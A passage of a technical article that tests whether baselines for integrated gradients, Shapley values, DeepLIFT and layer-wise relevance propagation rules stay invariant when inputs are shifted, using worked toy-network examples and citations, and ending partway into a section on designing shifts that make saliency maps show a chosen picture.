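IGᵢ(x; x′) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the image (α = 1), and the factor in front of it is the change in pixel i between the two.

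### The shift cancels if the baseline moves too

Suppose the shifted network f2 receives the image x + m and the baseline x′ + m. The distance each pixel travels is unchanged, because

(x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′

Every image on the new line is the corresponding image on the old line plus m, so the gradients match at every point and their average is unchanged too. The attributions are therefore identical for any network and any constant shift, even one that differs from pixel to pixel.

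Software replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of images. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. The argument above holds for each step separately, so integrated gradients passes the test even with a crude sum if both runs use the same steps.

If the image moves but the baseline stays at x′, the result is

IG(f2, x + m; x′) = IG(f1, x; x′ − m)

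Shifting the inputs but not the baseline is therefore equivalent to explaining the original network with a different baseline. On MNIST, with x′ = 0 and m = −1, that baseline is 1 at every pixel, so the shifted network's map compares the digit with a page covered in ink instead of the blank page used for the original network's map.

### Zero and black

The two-pixel network from the earlier sections has the same gradient, (2, −1), everywhere, so IG multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the input minus the baseline. Assume the lowest pixel value in the dataset is 0 before the shift and −1 after it.

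| | Original network f1 | Shifted network f2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image | (1, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| Zero baseline | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Output at the zero baseline | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Attributions | (2, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Lowest-value baseline | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Output at the lowest-value baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attributions | (2, −0.5) | (2, −0.5) |

A quick check is to compare the two networks' outputs at their baselines. The networks give the same output for the image, so if their baseline outputs differ, completeness means that the two maps must differ. Equal baseline outputs don't prove that the maps match, since many different images can produce the same output.

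*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* reports the same pattern on MNIST. IG produced different heatmaps for the two networks with a zero baseline, but identical ones with a "black image" baseline, which sets every pixel to the lowest value in the dataset. The two baselines are the same blank image before the shift. They differ afterwards because the shift lowers the dataset's minimum to −1 but leaves the zero baseline unchanged. Applying SmoothGrad to IG did not change either result.

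Papers on IG often use "black" and "zero" interchangeably. Sundararajan and colleagues, for instance, describe their black image as one in which all pixel intensities are zero. That is correct only if the encoding stores black as 0. If preprocessing subtracts the dataset's average, a zero baseline is the average image, which for ImageNet is a uniform grey, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes.

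Zero baselines are still in use. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for attribution methods on molecules, sets every feature of its baseline to 0 on the grounds that all its networks predict "no pattern present" for this input. Requiring a neutral prediction is sensible, but a shift changes which input produces it. After the shift, f2 gives that prediction at m, and its output at 0 could be anything.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, defend a zero baseline on more general grounds. They argue that people and models both understand an image through its pixel values, and that the implicit baseline for those values is 0, much as stationary objects are the implicit baseline for a car's speed. But in the shifted MNIST, 0 represents full ink. Their argument therefore supports a black baseline, and supports a zero baseline only when black is encoded as 0. They also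 report that an object detector still outputs boxes and class scores for an all-black image, so black isn't necessarily neutral for the network.

### A checkered box breaks the black baseline

The checkered box that Kindermans and colleagues added to every digit showed up in the IG heatmaps for both baselines, so IG fails here with the black baseline too.

The black baseline has one value for the whole image, so it can't match a shift that varies between pixels. If the shift in the two-pixel network is m = (0, 0.5), the corrected bias is 1, the image becomes (1, 1), and the output is still 2. Because the first pixel hasn't changed, the lowest value in the dataset is still 0 and the black baseline stays at (0, 0). IG now gives (2, −1) instead of (2, −0.5), so the shift has doubled the second pixel's score without changing the output.

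The paper concludes that this shift makes "all IG reference points" fail. That is true of the two it tested, but not in general. Suppose the baseline takes the minimum separately at each pixel. For pixel i,

minimum of (xᵢ + mᵢ) over the dataset = minimum of xᵢ over the dataset + mᵢ

so this baseline moves by exactly m. In the example it becomes (0, 0.5), and the attributions return to (2, −0.5). On MNIST, every pixel is blank in some image, so the per-pixel minimum is a blank page before the shift and the picture of the box after it. Subtracting this baseline from a digit removes the box. A per-pixel mean or median works in the same way.

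Kindermans and colleagues mention a related remedy, normalizing the data to counter the shift before computing attributions. Subtracting each pixel's average does this, because the average also shifts by m, so the two datasets become identical. Using a zero baseline after that step is equivalent to using a per-pixel mean baseline on the original data. They don't regard normalization as a systematic solution, because there are other transformations it wouldn't counter.

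### Baselines made from the image, from noise or from data

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares several alternatives to a constant-colour baseline. It doesn't include the shift test, but we can work out each result from the derivation above. Integrated gradients passes exactly when shifting the data used to compute the baseline by m changes the baseline from x′ to x′ + m.

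A blurred copy of the image does so for a uniform shift. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so

blur(x + m) = blur(x) + blur(m)

If the blur's weights add up to 1, blurring leaves a uniform shift m unchanged, so the baseline also moves by m. Blurring does change a checkered box. The difference between image and baseline then gains m − blur(m), which is the detail that the blur removed, so the outlines of the squares can appear in the attributions. Even for a uniform shift, the baseline is wrong near the edges if the software pads the image with zeros before blurring it, because the padding doesn't shift with the data.

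Random baselines need more care. If every pixel is drawn uniformly from the valid range of pixel values, the experimenter has to shift the limits of that range, and a patterned shift requires separate limits for each pixel. Both runs must also use the same random numbers, or the maps will differ for reasons unrelated to the shift. A baseline made by adding Gaussian noise to the image follows any constant shift automatically. However, Sturmfels and colleagues also cut off values outside the valid range, so those limits have to shift too.

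The "maximum distance" baseline sets each pixel to whichever end of the valid range is farther from its current value. For an MNIST digit, this is roughly its photographic negative. If the experimenter shifts the digit to values between −1 and 0 but leaves the limits at 0 and 1, the baseline is 1 at every pixel and no longer depends on the digit.

Expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues introduced, uses real images as baselines. It averages IG over baselines from the training data:

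EGᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

The average runs over training images x′ and over values of α between 0 and 1. The shift adds m to every training image, so expected gradients passes the test for both uniform and patterned shifts. If the training set of the two-pixel network consists of (0, 0) and (1, 1), the average baseline is (0.5, 0.5) and the attributions are (1, 0). After the shift of −1, the average baseline is (−0.5, −0.5), the image is (0, −0.5), and the attributions are still (1, 0).

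Programmers often save a small background sample to a file and reuse it. The likely mistake is to change the preprocessing but not the file, which makes the method fail the test. Two runs with different random samples can also disagree, and Sturmfels and colleagues found that expected gradients needs more samples than IG to converge. *FRInGe* (2026) describes related methods that use chosen sets of baselines or weight the candidates. These pass under the same condition, as long as the choice and weighting don't depend on the encoding.

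| Baseline | Uniform shift | Checkered box | What the experimenter must redo after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Fails | Fails | Add m to the baseline by hand, which makes it pass |
| Lowest value in the dataset | Passes | Fails | Find the minimum of the shifted data |
| One average colour for the whole image | Passes | Fails | Average the shifted data |
| Per-pixel minimum or mean | Passes | Passes | Compute it at each pixel of the shifted data |
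| Blurred image | Passes | Fails | Blur the shifted image, without zero padding |
| Uniform noise or maximum distance | Passes | Passes only with separate limits for each pixel | Shift the limits and reuse the random numbers |
| Gaussian noise around the image | Passes | Passes | Reuse the noise and shift any cut-off limits |
| Training images | Passes | Passes | Shift the stored images and reuse the same sample |

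### Baselines chosen for each image

More recent work tends to choose a baseline to suit the image. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains classifiers of tissue slides by comparing a slide that contains a tumour with patches from slides that don't. The classifiers' inputs are embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent a patch. A zero vector may have an unintended meaning as an embedding, and the dataset mean tends to favour the more common class. Patches from the other class are real data, so any constant shift of the embeddings shifts the baseline too.

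*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) uses a generative model to turn a diseased scan into a healthy version, which serves as the baseline. The generator was trained on scans in the original encoding, so it also has to change, either through a correction like the classifier's or through a wrapper that subtracts m from its input and adds m to its output. If the experimenter corrects only the classifier, integrated gradients may fail the test because the generator is receiving unfamiliar pixel values.

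Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue that a neutral baseline must lie on the decision boundary, where the network's output does not favor one class over another. Their algorithm searches for points on the boundary and then chooses one for each input. The boundary of f2 is the boundary of f1 moved by m, so if the search starts from the shifted data and uses the same random numbers, it finds the corresponding points. The shift also leaves the distances between points unchanged. This baseline can therefore pass without anyone knowing m.

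Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the score at the baseline is close to zero, but they point out that this isn't sufficient. A tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can give it a score of zero for "elephant", and a map made with that baseline could contain traces of the microscope. So they also want the baseline to contain no signal. Many inputs have a near-zero score, so two teams could both follow the score check and still choose baselines that don't correspond to each other.

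### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. In a model, the members are features. If the features join one at a time, the Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the output when it joins, taken over all possible orders.

Computing a Shapley value requires deciding what the model outputs when some features are absent. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) compares several ways to do this. Baseline Shapley gives absent features their values from a baseline. Random Baseline Shapley averages the results over many baselines, such as a sample of training data. A third version averages the model's output over data points that match the input on the features present.

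Baseline Shapley evaluates the network on hybrids that take some pixels from the image and the rest from the baseline. If the image and the baseline are both shifted by m, every pixel i in each hybrid gains mᵢ, whichever source it came from. f2 then gives the same output for each shifted hybrid as f1 gave for the original, so the Shapley values can't change. This holds for the checkered box as well. If only the image is shifted, the hybrids combine shifted and unshifted pixels. In the two-pixel network, Baseline Shapley gives the same attributions as IG, so with a zero baseline they also go from (2, −0.5) to (0, 0.5).

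Random Baseline Shapley passes if the experimenter shifts the background sample and uses the same draws. For the third version, the experimenter must shift the whole dataset, so that data points that matched the image before the shift still match it. Exact matches are rare for continuous features, so Sundararajan and Najmi also tried counting values as equal when they differ by less than 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. A constant shift changes neither the differences nor the standard deviations. They also state an axiom, affine scale invariance, whose definition includes moving the baseline.

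### DeepLIFT

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which also explains the difference between an output and a reference output. It runs the input and the reference through the network and records how much each neuron's value differs. It then works backwards from the output. At a weighted sum, it multiplies each input's difference by its weight, so the bias drops out. At a ReLU, it uses the change in output divided by the change in input, in place of the gradient.

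If the reference shifts by m along with the image, the first-layer sums of f2 match those of f1 for both, so all later values and the attributions match too. If the reference doesn't shift, its first-layer sums differ between the two networks, and the first-layer biases affect the attributions.

A single neuron that outputs ReLU(x − 10), which Shrikumar and colleagues use for another purpose, shows how large the effect can be. For x = 11 the output is 1, and for a reference of 0 it is 0, so DeepLIFT gives the input a credit of 1. If we subtract 20 from the input, it becomes −9, and the corrected neuron computes ReLU(x + 10), so the output is still 1. If the reference also shifts to −20, its output is 0 and the credit is still 1. But if the reference stays at 0, its output is 10, so the credit becomes 1 − 10 = −9.

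On MNIST, Shrikumar and colleagues chose an all-zero reference because 0 is the background value. The same reasoning would give a reference of −1 in the shifted encoding. For DNA, one of their references is a shuffled copy of the sequence. Shuffling preserves a shift that is the same at every position but rearranges one that varies across positions.

DeepLIFT can pass the shift test even though, as Sundararajan and colleagues showed, it fails implementation invariance. That failure doesn't matter here because f1 and f2 have the same weights and internal steps. IG with a fixed zero baseline satisfies implementation invariance but fails the shift test.

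### A baseline can pass and still hide the object

Gradient times input gives no credit to a pixel whose value is 0. Similarly, IG gives no credit to a pixel whose value matches the baseline, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0. Sturmfels and colleagues show this with a photograph of a killer whale. With a black baseline, the black parts of the whale get no credit, although they make up much of the animal. If the baseline is another colour, pixels of that colour get no credit instead.

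Integrated gradients passes the test when the baseline shifts with the data, because the maps for the two encodings then match. But pixels equal to the baseline, such as those in the whale's black skin, still score 0 in both encodings.

In their medical example, a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient has a blood sugar of 0, which would be fatal. With an all-zero baseline, IG gives blood sugar no importance. If the hospital subtracts 100 from every reading and moves the baseline to −100, blood sugar still gets no importance, so the explanation is stable but leaves out the reason for the prediction.

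Geiger and colleagues describe a real case of this in pressure recordings from the oesophagus. Some disorders appear as missing pressure waves, so the diseased regions have low values. A zero baseline nearly matches those values, so the attribution disappears in the regions where a doctor most needs it.

With a mean baseline, IG can miss the importance of variables whose values are near the mean. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) tests IG on a simple three-variable model of chaotic motion, with the average state as the baseline, and IG assigns little importance to all three variables near the centre of the motion. The average may also be a state that never occurs, in which case the network's behaviour there may not mean much.

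Sturmfels and colleagues describe different weaknesses in the other baselines and don't name a best choice. A blurred baseline gives less credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours, and a maximum-distance baseline contains a lot of information about the original image. A random baseline can match a pixel by chance, though averaging over many draws helps. Expected gradients also averages over many draws to avoid being blind to a single colour, but it takes more computation.

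The shift test can't determine which baseline to use either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example of a model that multiplies two features, f(x) = x₁x₂, at the input (1, 1). IG gives (0.5, 0.5) with a baseline of (0, 0), and (0, 1) with a baseline of (1, 0). If each baseline moves with the data, both attributions stay the same under every constant shift. The first divides the credit for raising both features, and the second gives the effect of raising x₂ when x₁ is already 1.

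### What a study has to report

In a comparison on 500 ImageNet photographs, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) found that IG's score on one quality metric almost doubled when a blurred baseline replaced zero. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that such metrics also depend on a baseline of their own, and that the choice of that baseline can change the ranking of methods. A reader therefore needs to know which baseline a study used.

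*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. The third item is to state the baseline, for example "zero", "mean" or "blurred image", or, if the study averages over several baselines, their distribution and the number of samples. Other items cover the model and its training data, the definition of a feature, and any rescaling or clipping of the finished scores.

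None of the ten checklist items covers input scaling or centring. Researchers could complete the whole checklist and report a "zero baseline" without saying whether that means black, average grey or, on the shifted MNIST, solid ink. Someone who repeated the analysis with different preprocessing could follow the report exactly and get a different map. Giving the baseline in the original units, such as "black, stored as −1 after preprocessing", would prevent this, as would publishing the baseline as an image with the network's output for it.

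## Which relevance propagation rules pass?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from the score of one class and passes it back through the network layer by layer. The amount that a neuron holds along the way is its relevance. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the output neuron a relevance equal to its score.
2. Divide this relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportions that a rule determines.
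3. At each neuron in the layer below, add up the shares that arrive from above.
4. Repeat until the relevance reaches the pixels.

For example, if an output neuron adds the outputs of two ReLU neurons, 1.5 and 0.5, its score is 2. Relevance propagation assigns the two neurons relevances of 1.5 and 0.5, then divides each neuron's relevance among the pixels.

LRP is a family of rules, and users often apply different ones at different layers. Whether LRP passes the shift test depends only on the rule at the pixel layer. The original network f1 and the shifted network f2 have the same values, weights and biases everywhere above the first layer's sums, so each first-layer neuron receives the same relevance in both networks, whichever rules the upper layers use. The differences in pixel values and first-layer biases can affect the result only when those neurons divide their relevance among the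 pixels.

### The basic rule has a root point of zero

The basic rule, known as LRP-0 or the z-rule, divides a neuron's relevance R in proportion to weight times input:

Rᵢ = R × wᵢxᵢ / Σₖ wₖxₖ

The two-pixel network from the earlier sections is a single neuron, so relevance propagation divides the output between the pixels in one step. For the original image, the products of weight and input are 2 and −0.5, which add up to 1.5. Scaling them to add up to the output of 2 gives scores of about (2.67, −0.67). After the shift of −1, the products are 0 and 0.5, and scaling them to the same total gives (0, 2), so the second pixel now gets all the credit, although its score was negative before the shift.

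Other shifts distort the relevance scores more, because the products can nearly cancel while the output stays at 2. A shift of −1.4 turns the image into (−0.4, −0.9). The products are then −0.8 and 0.9, which sum to 0.1, so the rule multiplies them by 20 and returns (−16, 18). At a shift of −1.5, the products sum to zero and the rule divides by zero.

Deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) gives this rule a justification. It treats each neuron as a small function and approximates it by a first-order Taylor expansion around a root point x̃, where the neuron's output is zero. The contribution of input i is then its weight times its distance from the root point:

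Rᵢ = R × wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) / Σₖ wₖ(xₖ − x̃ₖ)

Setting the root point x̃ to zero gives the basic rule. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* uses this equivalence to explain its MNIST result, in which DTD with a zero root point produced different heatmaps for the two networks. If the root point moved by m along with the image, the differences xᵢ − x̃ᵢ would stay the same and so would the scores.

The shift also undermines the reason for choosing zero. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, justify a reference near zero for ReLU networks without biases. Multiplying every pixel by the same small positive number leaves the same ReLUs on, and the output approaches zero as that number shrinks. They add that such a reference is usually far from the image and causes spurious negative scores. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions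 with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, by Montavon and colleagues, allows biases in its one-layer network but requires them to be zero or negative, so that an all-zero input turns every neuron off.

The bias correction respects neither condition, since it can easily make a bias positive. In the shifted MNIST data, the all-zero image is solid ink, so there is no reason for its score to be zero, but the basic rule still uses this image as its reference point.

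### What happens to the bias

The basic rule above leaves the bias out of its denominator, but many implementations divide by the neuron's full sum, w·x + b. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, do this for transformers, the kind of network behind current chatbots. In their version each bias absorbs part of the relevance, so the scores of the input words add up to the output only if every bias is zero. They suggest checking an implementation by setting all the biases to zero and seeing whether the scores add up to the output.

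In the two-pixel network, dividing by the full sum gives the same scores as gradient times input, (2, −0.5) before the shift and (0, 0.5) after it. The two methods also agree in deeper ReLU networks. If a neuron's relevance is its output times the gradient at that output, dividing by its sum cancels the output and leaves the gradient. Multiplying by the weights then carries the gradient down one layer, as in backpropagation. Whether the basic rule equals gradient times input therefore depends on how it handles biases, but it fails the shift test either way.

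Arras and colleagues use this connection to compute LRP quickly. They rewrite a few of the transformer's nonlinear operations so that the outputs stay the same but the gradients change. Multiplying the altered gradients by the inputs then gives the LRP scores. AttnLRP, one of the variants they implement, loses some relevance at the softmax, which turns a list of numbers into proportions. They defend the loss by comparing it to a bias, since a softmax has nonzero outputs even when all its inputs are zero.

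The altered gradients improve the results considerably. Arras and colleagues tested whether each method could find the subject that determines whether a verb is singular or plural. On the language model Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP placed the subject among its two highest-scoring tokens (words or parts of words) for 88% of the sentences, compared with 37% for ordinary gradient times input. But AttnLRP still ends by multiplying by the input, which here is a token's embedding. If we added the same vector m to every embedding and corrected the network for the shift, each token's score would change by the product of m and its altered gradient. A method can therefore do well on a task like this and still fail the shift test.

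### Each rule searches in a direction

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, describe the DTD rules in a way that makes them easy to test. A rule starts at the neuron's input x and moves in some direction v until the neuron's sum reaches zero. The point where it stops is the root point:

x̃ = x − v × (w·x + b) / (w·v)

Substituting this into the DTD formula gives

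Rᵢ = R × wᵢvᵢ / Σₖ wₖvₖ

The formula now depends on the input and the bias only through v. A rule therefore passes the shift test if the shift leaves its search direction v unchanged. The basic rule, with the bias left out of the denominator, fails because it has v = x, and the shift changes x.

The **positive-weight rule**, or z⁺-rule, also uses the input as its direction, but only for inputs with positive weights. Montavon and colleagues derived it for inputs that can't be negative, such as the outputs of ReLUs. In the two-pixel network, it gives all the credit to the first pixel, for an attribution of (2, 0). After the shift, that pixel is 0, so the rule divides zero by zero.

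The z⁺-rule fails for upward shifts too, not just for shifts that create negative inputs, which it was never intended to handle. Under this rule, a neuron with weights (1, 1) and inputs (1, 0.5) divides its relevance in the ratio 2 to 1. Adding 1 to both inputs changes the ratio to 4 to 3. An older LRP rule, the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0, matches the z⁺-rule for non-negative inputs but keeps positive products of input and weight instead of positive weights. It can handle the shifted two-pixel image, but the shift changes its scores from (2, 0) to (0, 2).

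The **squared-weight rule**, or w²-rule, finds the nearest root point by moving in the direction of the weights. Each input's share is proportional to wᵢ², so the two-pixel network gets (1.6, 0.4) in both encodings. The rule passes for every constant shift, including the checkered box. Its drawback is that a neuron divides its relevance in the same proportions for every image that turns it on, and only the total depends on the image.

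The **bounded-pixel rule**, or zᴮ-rule, uses the lowest value lᵢ and the highest value hᵢ that each pixel can take. For a positive weight, the pixel's contribution is wᵢ(xᵢ − lᵢ), which grows with the pixel's distance above its minimum. For a negative weight, it is wᵢ(xᵢ − hᵢ), which is positive when the pixel is below its maximum. Both contributions depend on the difference between the pixel and a bound, so the shift cancels if the bounds move with the data.

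With bounds of 0 and 1, the contributions in the two-pixel network are 2 × (1 − 0) = 2 and −1 × (0.5 − 1) = 0.5. Scaling them to an output of 2 gives scores of (1.6, 0.4), which match the squared-weight rule only by coincidence. The shifted image gets the same scores with bounds of −1 and 0. If the experimenter leaves the bounds at 0 and 1, its contributions become 0 and 1.5, and its scores are (0, 2).

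| Rule at the pixel layer | Original image | After the shift of −1 | Constant-shift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (z) | (2.67, −0.67) | (0, 2) | Fails |
| Basic, with the bias in the denominator | (2, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) | Fails |
| Positive weights only (z⁺) | (2, 0) | Undefined | Fails |
| Squared weights (w²) | (1.6, 0.4) | (1.6, 0.4) | Passes |
| Bounded pixels (zᴮ), bounds shifted | (1.6, 0.4) | (1.6, 0.4) | Passes |
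| Bounded pixels (zᴮ), bounds not shifted | (1.6, 0.4) | (0, 2) | Fails |

The checkered box requires separate bounds for each pixel. The definition by Montavon and colleagues allows them, but if a user takes one minimum and one maximum for the whole dataset, the box will appear in the saliency map, as it does when integrated gradients uses a black baseline.

Their definition also requires lᵢ to be at most 0 and hᵢ to be at least 0, which is no longer true when a shift of +1 puts MNIST between 1 and 2. This requirement and the condition on the biases together guarantee that the rule can find a root point. The search ends at an image in which every pixel with a positive weight has its lowest value and every pixel with a negative weight has its highest, and this image must turn the neuron off. If it does so in f1, the shifted image does so in f2, because the neuron's weighted sum plus bias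 is the same in both. The rule is therefore still guaranteed to find a root point after the shift, even when lᵢ and hᵢ no longer meet the requirement.

### What LRP's developers recommend for pixels

Montavon and colleagues chose between these rules based on the values the inputs can take. They used the z⁺-rule for higher layers, where inputs are ReLU outputs, and derived the zᴮ-rule for pixels.

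They also tried the pixel rules on pairs of MNIST digits. The network had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. They stored black as −0.5 and white as 1.5, and set the bounds of the zᴮ-rule to those two values. The zᴮ-rule's heatmaps were somewhat blurred but covered the digit well. The squared-weight rule's heatmaps were also blurred and did not line up as well with the digit.

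Montavon (2016) gives the same advice in *Tutorial*, a guide to implementing LRP last updated in 2019. The guide uses variants of the basic rule in the upper layers and switches to the zᴮ-rule for the final step to the pixels, because the earlier rules are "not applicable to pixel layers". For its MNIST images, the pixel values and the rule's bounds both run from −1 to 1. For photographs, its code normalizes the bounds with the same means and standard deviations as the image, so changing the means also moves the bounds.

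One of the tutorial's heatmaps highlights two horizontal bars of blank background next to a 3, where ink would turn the digit into an 8. Unlike gradient times input, the zᴮ-rule can assign relevance to such blank areas, because a blank pixel with a negative weight is as far as possible below its maximum allowed value.

The verdict on LRP in "The (Un)reliability of saliency methods" is therefore correct for the basic rule but too broad for the whole family of LRP rules. The paper tested a zero root point at the pixel layer but not the zᴮ-rule, which LRP's developers had already proposed for that layer. Its result is still a useful warning to anyone who applies one rule to the whole network. The warning also applies to language models, because embeddings, unlike pixels, have no natural minimum and maximum for the zᴮ-rule to use. Arras and colleagues, for example, use a version of the basic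 rule, with a small constant for numerical stability, all the way down to the embeddings.

### Does PatternAttribution pass by construction?

PatternAttribution estimates its search direction from data. Kindermans and colleagues, who proposed it together with PatternNet, assume that a neuron's input consists of a signal, which determines the output, and a distractor, which the weights filter out. A good root point would then be the distractor alone, so the search should move along the signal direction. This direction is the pattern a that PatternNet also uses, scaled so that w·a = 1. The rule becomes

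Rᵢ = R × wᵢaᵢ

PatternAttribution's propagation rule contains no pixel values, so if f2 reuses the patterns of f1, the attributions must match. In the MNIST experiment, PatternAttribution gave identical heatmaps for the uniform shift, and it was the only attribution method compared whose heatmap did not show the checkered box. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* concludes that the method is "by construction input invariant" because it gets its patterns from the covariance of the data, which compensates for the shift.

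As shown in the discussion of PatternNet, this is right for the linear formula but not in general for the ReLU formula, where the shift adds the term m(E₊[y] − E[y]). The term would vanish if E₊ and E averaged over the same images, so it is worth checking that they don't.

The derivation by Kindermans and colleagues starts by splitting the covariance in two:

cov[x, y] = π₊(E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) + (1 − π₊)(E₋[xy] − E₋[x]E[y])

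Here π₊ is the fraction of images that turn the neuron on, and E₋ is the average over the rest. In both brackets, E[y] is the average over all images. A shift adds m(E₊[y] − E[y]) to the first bracket and m(E₋[y] − E[y]) to the second. These terms sum to zero when weighted by π₊ and 1 − π₊, because adding a constant doesn't change a covariance. But the ReLU formula uses only the first bracket, so its extra term doesn't cancel.

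The software does the same calculation. *iNNvestigate Neural Networks!* (Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019), which Kindermans co-authored, introduced the first reference implementation of PatternAttribution. The Python package signxai contains a copy of iNNvestigate's pattern code, which averages x and xy over the active inputs but y over all inputs. The code also leaves the bias out of y, which doesn't change the result because a constant added to y cancels in the formula.

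The corner pixels of MNIST are blank in every image, so they carry no information. The original encoding sets them to 0, and the ReLU formula gives them a pattern of 0. When the shift changes them to −1, the formula gives them a nonzero pattern for any neuron that is active for some images and inactive for others. If the weights on these pixels aren't zero, PatternAttribution then assigns them relevance.

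In the two-image dataset from the PatternNet discussion, switching encodings changes the ReLU formula's attributions for the image that turns the neuron on from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The linear formula gives (0.5, 0.5) in both encodings.

The published heatmaps may have matched because Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues reused the patterns of f1, because they estimated new ones with the linear formula, or because the difference was too small to see. They give both formulas in their paper but don't specify which one they used to produce the maps. The pattern tool in iNNvestigate uses linear patterns by default and offers the ReLU version as an option.

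The choice between the linear and ReLU formulas matters because the ReLU formula seems to give better explanations. In the PatternNet paper, Kindermans and colleagues divided ImageNet photographs into patches of 9 × 9 pixels, replaced the highest-scoring patches with their average colour, and measured how quickly the classifier lost confidence. Confidence fell fastest by a large margin with the ReLU formula, while the linear formula did quite poorly. The linear formula is therefore weaker on this measure, although it certainly passes the shift test with newly estimated patterns. Subtracting each pixel's average before estimating the patterns would let the ReLU formula pass too.

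### When DTD reduces to gradient times input

Sixt and Landgraf prove that DTD is closer to gradient times input than its derivation suggests. They consider root points that are locally constant, which means that a small change in a layer's input doesn't move them. For a ReLU network, the relevance of the input is then

R(x) = R(x̃) + gradient ⊙ (x − x̃)

where R(x̃) is the relevance at the root point. If x̃ is zero and has no relevance, this is gradient times input. Sixt and Landgraf note that using one fixed root point for each region where the network is linear would be a perfectly valid choice, and an efficient one. Yet the developers of DTD wanted something more stable than the gradient.

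Like integrated gradients, relevance propagation rules with locally constant root points therefore pass the shift test exactly when the reference moves with the data.

The root points of the squared-weight and bounded-pixel rules vary with the input, so this result doesn't cover them. Sixt and Landgraf object to such rules for a different reason. The relevance formula depends on how the root point varies, which the theory hardly restricts, so a suitable choice of root points could justify any explanation. DTD therefore doesn't determine which rule is right, and the shift test excludes only some of the candidates.

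Sixt and Landgraf also checked whether the usual rules satisfy the theory's assumptions. A first-order Taylor expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input. They built a small random network with three layers and non-positive biases, and compared the gradients at 1,000 inputs with those at their root points. Every rule tested had root points outside the input's region, and for one rule only 38.7% of root points had the same gradient as the input. This was a single untrained network, but they expect more mismatches in deeper networks, which have many more regions.

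A more practical concern about the z⁺-rule comes from earlier work that Sixt and Landgraf discuss, in which Sixt and colleagues found that some LRP maps stayed the same when they randomized the network's last layer. The z⁺-rule propagates relevance through non-negative matrices, and multiplying many of these together quickly fixes the map's shape, so only its overall strength can vary. A network that uses the z⁺-rule in its upper layers and the zᴮ-rule at the pixels, as Montavon and colleagues first proposed, can therefore pass the shift test with a map that barely depends on the class it is supposed to explain. Using the basic rule in the fully connected layers restores the dependence on the class, but the map remains insensitive to the later convolutional layers.

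### Merging normalization layers can change the result

LRP's rules are written for weighted sums, but many networks also contain batch-normalization layers. In a trained network, such a layer subtracts a stored mean from each input, divides by a stored standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Zennit, an open-source LRP library, can temporarily merge these layers with neighbouring linear layers before computing relevance, which is the remedy Pahde discusses.

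The two-pixel network shows how merging can change the scores. Suppose the neuron has no bias and a normalization layer after it adds the 0.5. If relevance passes straight through that layer, the neuron divides all of it between the pixels, and the scores are (2.67, −0.67). Merging the layer into the neuron makes the 0.5 the neuron's bias, and a rule that includes the bias in its denominator then gives (2, −0.5).

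Whether the basic rule passes the shift test can also depend on merging. Suppose instead that the normalization layer comes first and subtracts a stored mean from the pixels. An experimenter can then compensate for the shift by adding m to the stored mean and leaving the neuron's bias unchanged. The neuron receives (1, 0.5) in both networks, and if relevance again passes straight through the normalization layer, the scores are (2.67, −0.67) both times. If the software merges the two layers, the stored mean becomes part of the bias, and the neuron receives (1, 0.5) for the original image but (0, −0.5) for the shifted one. The basic rule then gives (0, 2) for the shifted image and fails. The bounded-pixel rule gives (1.6, 0.4) in all four cases, as long as its bounds are in the units that the neuron receives.

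## Can a shift be designed to make an explanation show a chosen picture?

The checkered box appeared in the gradient times input maps because a shift m adds m times the gradient to every map. Someone who knows the gradient can therefore choose an m that produces a particular map. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* demonstrates this with a hand-drawn cat.

### Solving for the shift

Let x̂ be one digit, g the gradient of the output at that digit, and s the map that the experimenter wants, with a target score for every pixel. The shift is

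m = s / g − x̂

where the division is pixel by pixel. The shifted digit is then x̂ + m = s / g. The gradient of f2 at the shifted digit is still g, so gradient times input gives g ⊙ (s / g) = s, which is the target.

In the two-pixel network, the gradient is (2, −1) and the image is (1, 0.5). Suppose the target is (3, 3). In the last column of the table, each entry of the shift must lie between −0.3 and 0.3, the range Kindermans and colleagues used for the cat.

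| | Original | Designed shift | Designed shift, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | (0, 0) | (0.5, −3.5) | (0.3, −0.3) |
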